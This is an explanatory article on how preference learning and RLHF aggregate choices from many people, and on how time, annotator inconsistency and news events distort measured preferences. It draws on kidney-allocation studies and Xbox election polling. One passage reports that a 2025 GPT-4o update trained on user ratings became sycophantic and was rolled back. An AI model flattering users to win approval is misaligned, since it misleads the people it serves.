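# Learning Collective Preferences That Change from Hour to Hour

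## How systems learn from many people, and where time enters

Preference learning means fitting a model of what people want to the choices or ratings they give. AI developers rely on it when nobody can fully specify how a system should behave, such as how blunt to be with a worried patient or how much to tell someone about a disputed election. They show people pairs of possible answers, record which one each person picks, and train the system to produce more answers like those. When many people take part and disagree, the process resembles an election.

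An election takes place on a set date, though, while training data are usually collected over weeks or months. The standard methods treat every answer as evidence about one fixed set of preferences, even though people's answers change. The same person can answer the same question differently from one day to the next, a news story can shift thousands of answers at once, and at midnight people may want things that they hoped that afternoon they wouldn't want. Combining such answers is a problem in statistics and voting theory, but it also requires deciding which moment's preferences the system should follow.

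### From choices to scores

The best-known form of preference learning in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, which until then had simply continued whatever text it received, to follow instructions. First, contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict with a numerical score how much the contractors would like any answer. Finally, the language model answered further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a training algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers that scored higher.

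People who compare or rate outputs in this way are called annotators. OpenAI had a team of 40, who ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the result reflects the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly those annotators and the researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values.

Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, gives the usual reason for asking people to choose: judging which of two answers is better is far easier than writing a good one. But a training algorithm needs numbers, and choices are not numbers. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person chooses one answer over the other:

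P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If A and B have equal scores, 50% of people choose A. If A's score is higher by 0.2, 55% choose A; a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only the gaps matter, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. To fit the model, a developer finds the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is easy with only two answers and plenty of choices. If 55% chose A, the gap is the natural logarithm of 55/45, which is about 0.2.

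On this reading, the 45% who chose B are noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the assumption that each item has a latent strength, which people's choices reflect noisily. This is reasonable when annotators misclick or tire, but less so when 45% of them want something else.

### One score for everybody

If annotators disagree, a single score per answer cannot reproduce everyone's ranking. Fitting the scores therefore applies an aggregation rule, meaning any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, score or decision, even if nobody chose the rule on purpose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every preference-learning objective implicitly defines a collective decision rule.

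For the Bradley–Terry model the rule has a name. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting one set of scores to everybody's pooled choices ranks the options by their Borda count, after the eighteenth-century voting method of Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's Borda count is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. The reason is short, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set it out. At the best-fitting scores r*, the win rate that the model predicts for an option y, averaged over its rivals z, must equal the win rate in the data:

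Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r*(y) − r*(z)).

If the two sides differed, raising or lowering that option's score would improve the fit. The right-hand side increases with r*(y), so one option has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

Borda is one of many voting rules, and different rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters who rank three options, here called X, Y and Z. Borda gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Z wins with 25 points to 24 for Y and 20 for X, although only six voters put Z first. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and recounts, picks X. A third method, which builds its ranking from head-to-head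 majorities and discards the weakest of them when they conflict, picks Y. Borda favors options that most people find acceptable over options that some love and others reject, and Halpern and colleagues record the old complaint that it therefore favors blandness.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Ordinary data handling can also change the rule. Many developers reduce several annotators' judgments on a pair to a majority verdict before fitting the reward model, and Halpern and colleagues point out that this yields the Copeland rule instead, which counts how many head-to-head contests an option wins. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities if a single annotator labels each comparison. The Borda result has held up as a first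 approximation, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) still treats it as the known starting point.

All these rules agree when there are only two options. The Borda count of A is then the share of people who choose A, and the pooled score ranks A first exactly when a majority does. Any error in a two-option case therefore has a cause other than the voting rule.

### Stationarity and the hourly panel

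Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influences people's choices but is not given to the model. This includes the annotator's identity and the date. In one of their examples, what a population prefers varies with the weekday or the season, and the model ignores when each comparison took place. Their theorem covers this case too, so a model fit to pooled data averages over hours in the same way as it averages over people.

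Such averaging is harmless under the assumption of stationarity, which is that the preferences behind the data do not change during or after collection. This assumption is so common that researchers rarely argue for it. Siththaranjan and colleagues begin their account of standard preference learning with "a fixed probability" that people will prefer one given option to another. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, list fixed voters with fixed preferences among the common assumptions of voting theory, and keep preferences fixed in their own model of RLHF. The assumption fits the Bradley–Terry model's use in contests between players. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the outcome of each game is random but a player's ability is fixed. Lambert, however, writes that annotators' preferences "drift during and after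 labeling".

The hourly panel is an invented numerical example of what can go wrong. An AI assistant often receives a certain sensitive question, and it can give either a detailed answer (A) or a short referral elsewhere (B). Every hour 1,000 people choose between the two, and the assistant uses the answer the majority chose. Normally 55% choose A. Then a news story related to the question breaks, and for six hours the measured share for A is 41%, a score gap of about −0.36. Afterwards it returns to 55%.

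The 14-percentage-point drop is too large for chance to explain. If each hour's thousand were a fresh random sample, chance alone would move the share by about 1.6 percentage points in a typical hour.

An assistant that follows each hour's majority gives A, switches to B for six hours, and switches back. Suppose the developer instead pools six normal hours with the six hours after the story and fits one score to all 12,000 choices. People chose A 3,300 times in the normal hours and 2,460 times in the others, for a total of 5,760, or 48%. There was no hour when 48% of people wanted A. Because the pooled share is below half, the assistant switches to B and keeps giving B after the story has faded and 55% of people want A again. A bigger panel wouldn't fix this, because a million people an hour would give the same 48% with a smaller margin of error.

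The figure is a correct average of those twelve hours but a bad forecast of the thirteenth. It also depends heavily on how many normal hours the developer happens to collect, even when nobody's opinion differs. With 11 normal hours instead of six, the pooled share is just above 50% and A wins. With a full week of data, including the story, it is 54.5%.

RLHF shifts probabilities, so the switch would be less abrupt than under a strict majority rule, but it can come close. In the idealized version that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(βr), where β sets how hard training pushes toward high scores. If a model starts out equally likely to give A or B and β is 10, training on normal hours makes it give A 88% of the time. Training on the mixed twelve, where the gap is −0.08, makes it give A 31%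 of the time, so a seven-point difference in the data produces a 57-point difference in behavior.

### Volatility, reaction to news and time inconsistency

Three difficulties can upset stationarity, and they call for different remedies.

Volatility is variation in people's answers, each time they are asked, that has no common cause. One member of the panel picks A at nine o'clock and B at ten, another does the reverse, and the total stays near 55%. Studies measure volatility by asking the same people the same question twice. It makes a particular person's view harder to determine, but most of it cancels out in a large sample.

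Reactions to news do not cancel out, because many people move in the same direction during the same hours. Recruiting more respondents only makes the 41% estimate more precise. During the six hours, it is also impossible to tell from the figure what kind of shift it is. It may be a real change of opinion, either one that fades within hours or days or one that lasts. It may also be a composition effect, in which the story draws different people to the panel and the measured share falls although no one has changed their mind.

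Time inconsistency means preferring one plan in advance and another when the moment comes, without having learned anything relevant in between. Suppose someone asks the panel's members on a quiet morning what the assistant should do in the hours after an upsetting story, and they say it should keep giving the detailed answer. When the story arrives, they choose the referral instead. If they learned something relevant from the story, such as that a detailed answer had led someone to harm, they have reasonably revised their view. If they learned nothing relevant and merely feel differently, they are inconsistent over time. The assistant can then follow only one of their two answers, and better measurement cannot settle which, because both are sincere and the developer may already know both exactly.

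Opinions change on time scales from minutes to decades. Within minutes, a person who sees the same pair of answers twice may choose differently. Over hours and days, people respond to events, and within weeks it becomes clear whether the response has worn off. Over months, they get used to a new technology and start to expect different things of it. Over decades, one generation replaces another, and majorities on moral questions reverse. We focus here on changes over hours to weeks. Retraining a system every few months is enough to follow a change that takes ten years, but a change that takes six hours enters the data only if someone happens to be collecting data at the time. It may then stay in the system until the next round of training.

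### How often deployed systems update

Developers' documents give intervals from under two hours to several months. The short intervals are for systems that learn from what users do, and the longer ones are mostly for systems that learn from what people say they prefer.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that collecting comparisons and retraining "can be iterated continuously", though most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrained both the preference model and the assistant roughly every week on new choices by crowdworkers. They did this as research, giving the new models back to the crowdworkers to produce the next batch of comparisons. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta also collected comparisons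 weekly, gathering more than a million in 14 batches. Over those batches, annotators increasingly rated the two answers as nearly equal, which the paper attributes to the models improving until both answers were good. Recorded preferences can therefore shift from week to week because the answers being compared have changed, even when the people have not.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta handled old data differently in two parts of training its next generation of models. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on every comparison collected so far, pooling all periods together. For direct preference optimization, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, it used only the latest batches.

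Products that reach the public have tended to change less often than weekly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster schedule for Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with eight new versions between August 2024 and April 2025, or nearly one a month, each tested on live users for seven days.

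Withdrawing an update takes much less time. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that, among other changes, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The model became noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI thinks the ratings probably contributed. On April 28 it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces a statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time.

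The fastest published cycles come from Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the company takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its code-suggestion model and collect the data for the next training step. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. The same report says that most other providers train on static datasets or use paid annotators, and release a new model every few months. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) puts the cycle for Cursor's larger coding model at about five hours. Either system could therefore respond to a six-hour shift in what users want before the shift ends.

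However, neither system asks people what they prefer. Cursor's signals come from what programmers do, such as accepting a suggestion or sending a dissatisfied follow-up. Signals from behavior can reflect opinions formed at different times. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on the heart reactions that users leave on a chatbot's messages, and mentions whether a user returns the next day as another possible signal. A heart records the user's reaction on reading the answer, while a return visit also reflects what they came to think of it overnight.

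The hourly panel is thus slightly ahead of documented practice. Developers have used stated choices in cycles of weeks or months, and Cursor has reached the panel's speed only by learning from users' behavior.

### Whether anyone records the hour

Nie and colleagues provide a rare measurement of how well old choices predict new ones. They trained a reward model on comparisons up to a batch dated September 23, 2024. When annotators judged finished conversations, the reward model picked the answer they preferred 72.5% of the time on that batch, but only 56% to 58% of the time on the three batches from October to December. When annotators chatted live with a model, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61% to between 50% and 51%, no better than chance.

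These figures do not establish that the annotators' tastes changed, because the conversations and the models writing the answers also varied from batch to batch. There is also evidence against such a change. A reward model trained on everything through December scored 74.2% on September's finished conversations, slightly better than the September model had. If the later choices had flatly contradicted the earlier ones on similar material, one model should have fit both poorly. Nie and colleagues attribute the compatibility to annotation guidelines that they deliberately kept almost constant.

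They could make the comparison only because Meta had dated its batches. The standard training record has no field for a date. Halpern and colleagues describe each record as a prompt, the answer that the annotator preferred and the answer that the annotator rejected. Training minimizes a sum over these records, so their order doesn't affect the best-fitting scores. A publisher may keep the date in a separate column, but the method doesn't require one. Bai and colleagues sorted their comparisons into three tranches according to how the responding models had been trained, which gives a rough sequence but not the hour of each comparison. Lambert observes that very few open models come with fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected, and names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples.

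When a dataset lacks dates, researchers have no direct way to find where a news event affected the answers, and they cannot give older answers less weight than newer ones.

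## When the same person gives different answers

Dates would show when a person's answers changed, but not why. The person may never have had an opinion, may have formed one on the spot, may have been tired or upset, or may have reconsidered. Only reconsidering is a change of mind in the ordinary sense, but all four look the same in a training record.

### Four sources of a changed answer

Some people have no opinion and answer anyway. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers were often so weakly related that they looked random. He took this to mean that many of them had no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to RLHF and call such an answer a non-attitude. People give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I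 don't know" option to a survey greatly changes the distribution of answers.

John Zaller, another political scientist, argued instead in 1992 that people do have thoughts about a question, but the thoughts point in several directions, and people answer from whichever ones are on their mind. Suppose a member of the hourly panel has three reasons to want the detailed answer (A) and one reason to want the referral (B). If she answers from one reason drawn at random, she picks A 75% of the time. If she draws three times and goes with the majority, she picks A 84% of the time, although her reasons are the same. Psychologists call such a preference constructed because the person builds it when asked. The wording of the question can affect which reasons come to mind.

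A panel member who is torn, with two reasons on each side, would pick A half the time. Someone who has never thought about the matter and has no opinion would also pick A half the time, so their records would look the same.

A person's state can also change their answers. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three annotators through successive batches of texts. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 texts in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, which suggests they were paying less attention. The trend was consistent for only two of the three.

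Finally, people change their minds for good reasons. The participants in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) rated an AI's answers when they received them and again later. After acting on the answers, they often revised their first ratings, especially for accuracy and relevance. The later ratings are better evidence in this case because the participants knew more about the advice after trying it.

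### Measuring stability

When researchers repeat a question, response stability is the share of times that a person gives their own most frequent answer:

response stability = times the person gave their usual answer / times they saw the question.

Someone who picks A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 80%. With two options the figure can't fall below 50%, and in a short series chance tends to keep it well above that. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will score 62% on average over ten repetitions, 66% over six and 75% over two. The measure therefore overstates the stability of the least steady people.

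Many studies ask only twice and report how often the two answers match, which is lower than how often the person gives their usual answer. If someone gives their usual answer 85% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last, two of their answers will match about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²).

People can also change how they decide without ever seeing the same question twice. To detect this, researchers fit a model to each session's choices, which estimates how much weight the person gave to each consideration. They then compare the models' predictions on new cases. Model stability is the agreement between two sessions' models beyond what chance would produce:

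model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models agree on 80% of new cases and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.6. If they always agree, it is 1.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Both measures come from research on the moral choice of which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues ran two small studies of up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 comparisons per session. They analyzed data from 19 people in one study and 52 in the other.

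In the larger of the two studies, response stability was at least 99% on three repeated comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% on three that divided the participants. All but five of the 52 people changed a repeated answer at least once. A pop-up asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time, so misclicks don't explain the changes. On one of the divisive comparisons, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it, so haste doesn't explain the changes either.

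Close choices explain more of the changes in a person's answers. Boerstler and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much priority each person gave each patient. The closer the two patients' priorities were, the less stable the person's answer was. Someone who is nearly indifferent between two patients can pick different ones on different days without being confused.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the design with more people and fewer sessions. They recruited 1,410 participants, of whom 1,227 passed every attention check. The analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three of the five planned sessions. Sessions lasted about 22 minutes and were about 45 hours apart on average. Each contained 60 comparisons between patients described by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past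 violent crimes. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time so that participants wouldn't recognize the repeats.

On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Answers were steadiest when seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and much less steady when the features were more evenly balanced. People who considered more features answered less consistently, and those who took longer to answer were also modestly less consistent.

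The models fit to each session also became less similar as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12 between model stability and elapsed time. This correlation is weak, but random variation alone would not produce it, because two sessions would then differ as much after two days as after eight.

Models fit to different sessions can disagree even when a person's preferences haven't changed, because a model fit to 60 choices is imprecise. Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule, and the models from different sessions agreed on only about 88% of cases, compared with about 80% for real participants. The method could therefore account for more than half of the apparent inconsistency. Models of two different people, each fit to all of that person's sessions, agreed on 73% to 75% of cases, so participants agreed with themselves across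 sessions only slightly more than they agreed with other people.

Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They narrowed in the same way, but started out using more features |
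| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They kept using many features and changed the weights considerably |

The narrowing in the top two rows has at least two possible explanations. People may have tired and fallen back on a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they cared about. A developer would want to ignore a shortcut and follow a settled view, but Keswani and colleagues concluded that choices alone are not enough to tell which it was.

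They also trained AI models to predict the participants' choices. A neural network trained on one person's choices was wrong 16 percentage points more often for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The difference was only five points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled choices, but that model made more errors in all four groups.

Part of this difference is unavoidable. If a person's response stability is 85%, a model that always predicts their usual answer will be wrong 15% of the time, and more training won't help if the departures are random. Growing errors are a better sign of real change, because purely random departures would keep the error rate flat. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, errors for the group that was unstable on both measures rose with the number of comparisons since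 training in three cases out of four.

The 6% to 20% range may be too low for the general public, since people who return for a third session probably answer more consistently than those who drop out. It may also be too high for people with something at stake, because these participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients.

### Annotators, and changes within a day

Researchers rarely check whether annotators agree with themselves. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported such a check.

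The available figures vary by task. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If their answers were independent, that corresponds to a response stability of about 80%, at the low end of the kidney range. People were less consistent on choices they had originally marked as slight preferences, and the researchers excluded those choices when they tested models. Ratings in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were much steadier. Annotators who saw the same pair of AI responses again after a delay changed their scores by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

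The hourly panel raises the question of how much people's preferences change within a day. No published study seems to follow the same annotators from hour to hour, though a brief search of preprints could easily miss one. The closest is *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), in which two annotators marked whether a stylistic habit in research papers was annoying. When items were repeated without the annotators' knowledge, one gave the same label 61 times out of 80 and the other 67 out of 80. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on recent papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labeled on different days, but stayed flat within each batch. This is only a hint that people's standards shift between sittings rather than during them, since the study had just two annotators.

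Other studies record the hour but don't show whether the same person's preferences change with it. *SCOOTER* (2025) compared image ratings by the time of day at which people started and found them mostly consistent, but different people were working at different hours. *Minority Reports* (2025) plotted how often labelers disagreed with the majority at each hour, but its questions had correct answers, so the plots show accuracy rather than preference. The larger of Boerstler and colleagues' studies and the one by Keswani and colleagues both repeated comparisons within a session. Those repeats could show how much people's answers change in 20 minutes, but neither paper reports that figure separately.

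### When averaging helps

For a system that follows a majority, individual instability matters only if it survives in the total. Suppose that 55% of people usually favor A, and that everyone independently gives the opposite of their usual answer 15% of the time, a realistic rate for a hard question. The measured share for A is then

0.55 × 0.85 + 0.45 × 0.15 = 0.535.

The majority shrinks to 53.5%. With a new random sample of 1,000 people every hour, B would get the majority by chance about once in 80 hours, compared with once in 1,500 hours if nobody flipped. A larger sample would make this rarer, but it would not restore the lost 1.5 percentage points, because flipping moves every share toward 50%.

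This also affects training. The score gap between A and B falls from 0.20 to 0.14, so in the idealized form of RLHF with β = 10, the trained model would give A 80% of the time instead of 88%.

The same 53.5% would appear if 70% of people never wavered and the other 30% had no opinion and answered at random. The total is therefore not enough to tell whether everyone is slightly unsteady or only some people are guessing. Asking each person the same question repeatedly would separate the two cases, because in the second case only the people guessing would change their answers.

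Even independent errors can overturn a majority if one side makes more of them. Suppose 55% of people prefer A. If A's supporters flip their answers 15% of the time and B's supporters only 5%, A's measured share is 49%, and B wins.

Errors that many people share, like reactions to news, don't cancel out in an average. Ghafouri and colleagues found examples of both shared errors and errors that cancel when the same annotators rated the harm of differently worded versions of what the researchers judged to be the same request. For two versions of a request about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart on a 100-point scale, but the averages were almost identical, at 48 and 49, because the differences went in both directions. For two versions of a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, 24% of annotators differed by that much, and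 the averages were 80 and 65 because many people found the same wording more alarming.

Time can have the same effect as wording. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves, along with one human idea that stayed the same. The unchanged idea scored 0.44 points higher in the second wave because the raters had become more generous. The new AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher, so their increase was not evidence of better ideas. Repeating an item is an easy way to detect shared drift.

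Distress might also lead annotators to make the same errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that annotators under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but does not measure the effect. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who see violent and abusive material all day, and there is little direct evidence about people who rank AI answers.

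In their model, such an effect would shift the overall share of answers choosing A by f × δ, where f is the fraction of answers that come from people in the altered state and δ is the change in their probability of choosing A. For example, a 15-point change in a fifth of the answers would shift the overall share by three points, however many annotators there are.

A separate problem arises if people who work together also tend to answer alike, because each additional answer then provides less new information. For 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within groups, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate

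1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

effectively independent answers. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF annotators, so the 0.1 is only illustrative. But if it applied to the hourly panel, the typical chance error would be about seven percentage points instead of 1.6, and the 14-point drop after the news story would no longer be clearly too large for chance.

In the audit, researchers would test whether annotators' preferences change with time at work or exposure to upsetting material. If the preferences stayed constant after researchers accounted for the topic, the AI model and the instructions, the hypothesis would lose support. The most direct test requires individual annotators' records, which only the companies have.

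### Whether filtering removes noise or people

A developer might leave out inconsistent annotators to reduce noise. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this and reported that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

The ratings came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated 150 requests to an AI from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests, for which a small shift in the average can change the verdict. A more typical set of requests would probably produce fewer flips.

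The headline figure of 18.6% appears to add together the results of two opposite filters. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median into a more consistent and a less consistent half, repeatedly drew five people per request, and compared the majority verdicts with those from the full pool. Of the 150 verdicts, 17 (11.3%) changed when the researchers used only the more consistent half, and 11 (7.3%) changed when they used only the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half therefore changed only 11.3% of the verdicts. Even a random half would change some borderline verdicts, so the effect of inconsistency itself is probably smaller still.

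Nobody in this dataset rated the same request twice. Ghafouri and colleagues instead measured inconsistency by grouping the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and comparing the spread of each person's ratings within a theme with the spread in random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who rates every request about self-harm as highly harmful therefore gets a lower inconsistency score than someone who rates a worried parent's question differently from a request for instructions, even if the second person would repeat every rating exactly.

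On this measure, the less consistent half rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not neutral noise, since it goes with more permissive judgments. The difference could still come from noise, because random ratings average 50, so careless raters will look permissive on any request that careful people rate at 80. But it could also reflect a real difference in outlook between people who judge a request by its topic and people who judge it by its details, in which case the filter removes a point of view.

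In Li and colleagues' own results, some disagreement about harm depended on who was answering. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal participants gave lower ones. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits were weak predictors of inconsistency, so the filter does not single out an obvious demographic group, though it may still single out people who think differently. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people to rate the same requests again and check whether the permissive raters repeated their ratings.

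Ghafouri and colleagues did have true repeats in another dataset, PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot answers. They examined 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, largely by judging whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference. The counts are therefore informed judgments rather than measurements of what people were thinking.

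### Whether unstable answers should count

The argument for discarding unstable answers is that a real preference produces the same answer whenever the same question comes up. Many annotators give different answers to the same question, so by this argument those answers are not preferences, and a system meant to follow preferences should ignore them.

The claim about real preferences is too strong. Someone who chooses A on 75% of occasions has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent as a score gap of about 1.1. The model depends on such variation, since no finite gap would fit a person who always chose A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for many cases, but object that the same 75% could come from someone who picks whichever answer appears first, if A appeared first three times out of four. Those choices would not show any preference for A. To tell the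 two cases apart, a developer has to vary the order and wording as well as repeat the question.

There is good evidence that people change their answers to the same question when it involves a difficult kidney choice, but the inconsistency scores behind the 18.6% figure don't establish this.

The remaining question is whether to ignore answers that don't express a preference. Dropping people who answer at random would do no harm, and in the example above it would restore the majority from 53.5% to 55%, but these people are hard to identify. Suppose a developer asks everyone the same question six times and keeps only those who give the same answer at least five times. This rule would keep 22% of the people who answer at random and drop 46% of those who favor A and say so three times out of four.

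Discarding inconsistent answers would also remove the most useful data. People waver most on close calls, and as Boerstler and colleagues point out, close calls reveal the most about how a person weighs one consideration against another. The remaining answers would mostly be to easy questions, on which people already agree and an AI system needs the least guidance.

Ghafouri and colleagues also propose a milder option, which is to give inconsistent annotators less weight instead of none. This still shifts the result if those annotators tend to share the same preferences, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether either approach produces better reward models. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project to collect the evidence would add only $250. Repeats show how often people change their answers but not why, so Keswani and colleagues recommend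 also asking people for the reasons behind their choices.

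## What a news event does to measured opinion

After the news story, the share of the hourly panel favoring the detailed answer (A) drops from 55% to 41%. Part of that drop may be a real change of opinion, and part may be a composition effect, meaning a change in who responded. The best-documented attempt to separate the two concerns an American presidential debate.

### Two polls and a debate

Barack Obama and Mitt Romney held their first televised debate on October 3, 2012, and most commentators thought Obama did badly. In mid-September, the Pew Research Center had polled registered voters and found Obama ahead by 51% to 42%. In its poll of October 4–7, the two men were tied at 46%. Romney led in nine of the twelve polls taken by various organizations in the week after the debate.

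Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, also looked at how people in the same Pew polls said they had voted in 2008. In September, 47% recalled voting for Obama and 32% for his opponent, John McCain. In October the figures were 42% and 37%. Obama's support in the 2012 race had fallen by the same five percentage points. In other organizations' polls, too, the more the share of Democrats in a sample dropped after the debate, the more Obama's support dropped.

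Disheartened Democrats may have been less willing to talk to pollsters that week. Or people who no longer liked Obama may have misremembered how they had voted or stopped calling themselves Democrats. Pew interviewed different people in the two polls, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

### The Xbox panel

To follow the same people over time, Gelman and colleagues ran a daily poll on Microsoft's Xbox game console during the last 45 days of the campaign. Xbox Live subscribers received no invitation and had to find the poll on the home page, where they could answer it once a day. They gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote only once, before their first poll. The poll collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. The analysis covers the 83,283 people who had answered at least once before the debate. They gave about four interviews each.

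The panel differed sharply from the electorate. Men made up 93% of the panel but 47% of voters, and 66% of panel members were aged 18 to 29, compared with 18% of voters in 2008. The researchers corrected for this with multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP).

The method starts by dividing the population into cells, one for each combination of characteristics. There are 6,528 cells, based on two sexes, four racial groups, four age bands, four levels of education and 51 places of residence (the states and Washington, D.C.). One cell contains white men aged 30 to 44 who finished college and live in California.

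Next, the researchers estimate Obama's share in each cell. Averaging the answers within each cell would not work, because about 7,500 people answered on a typical day, or roughly one per cell, and many cells were empty. A regression instead builds each cell's share from parts that many cells have in common:

P(Obama) = σ(b₀ + b_age + b_sex + b_race + b_education + b_state),

where σ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability in the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers can then estimate the views of older women in Wyoming without having interviewed any, as long as they have interviewed older people, women and people from Wyoming. "Multilevel" refers to the treatment of small groups. The model pulls the estimate for a state with few respondents toward the average of all states, but hardly moves the estimate for a state with many. The researchers fitted two of these regressions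 in sequence, one for whether a person supported either major candidate and one for whether that candidate was Obama.

Finally, post-stratification combines the cells in proportion to their size in the electorate:

estimate = Σ N_j p_j / Σ N_j,

where N_j is the number of voters in cell j and p_j is the estimated share there. As Gelman, Goel and colleagues explain in *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*, the cell sizes came from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008, so a pollster could have done the whole calculation before the 2012 election.

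Weighting works if the people in a cell who answer have similar views to those who don't, but this was not true after the debate. With cells based only on demographics and state, the Xbox data showed Obama's support falling by six points in four days, much like the media polls. But for about two weeks, Democrats were much less likely than Republicans to take part, even within the same demographic group. Among white Californian graduates, for example, a larger share of respondents were Republicans than before. Weighting gave that cell its correct size but could not change the mix of parties inside it.

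The researchers then added party, ideology and 2008 vote, each with three categories, which raised the number of cells to 176,256. The drop shrank to between two and three points, and Obama stayed ahead throughout the campaign. More than half of the apparent swing therefore came from changes in who responded.

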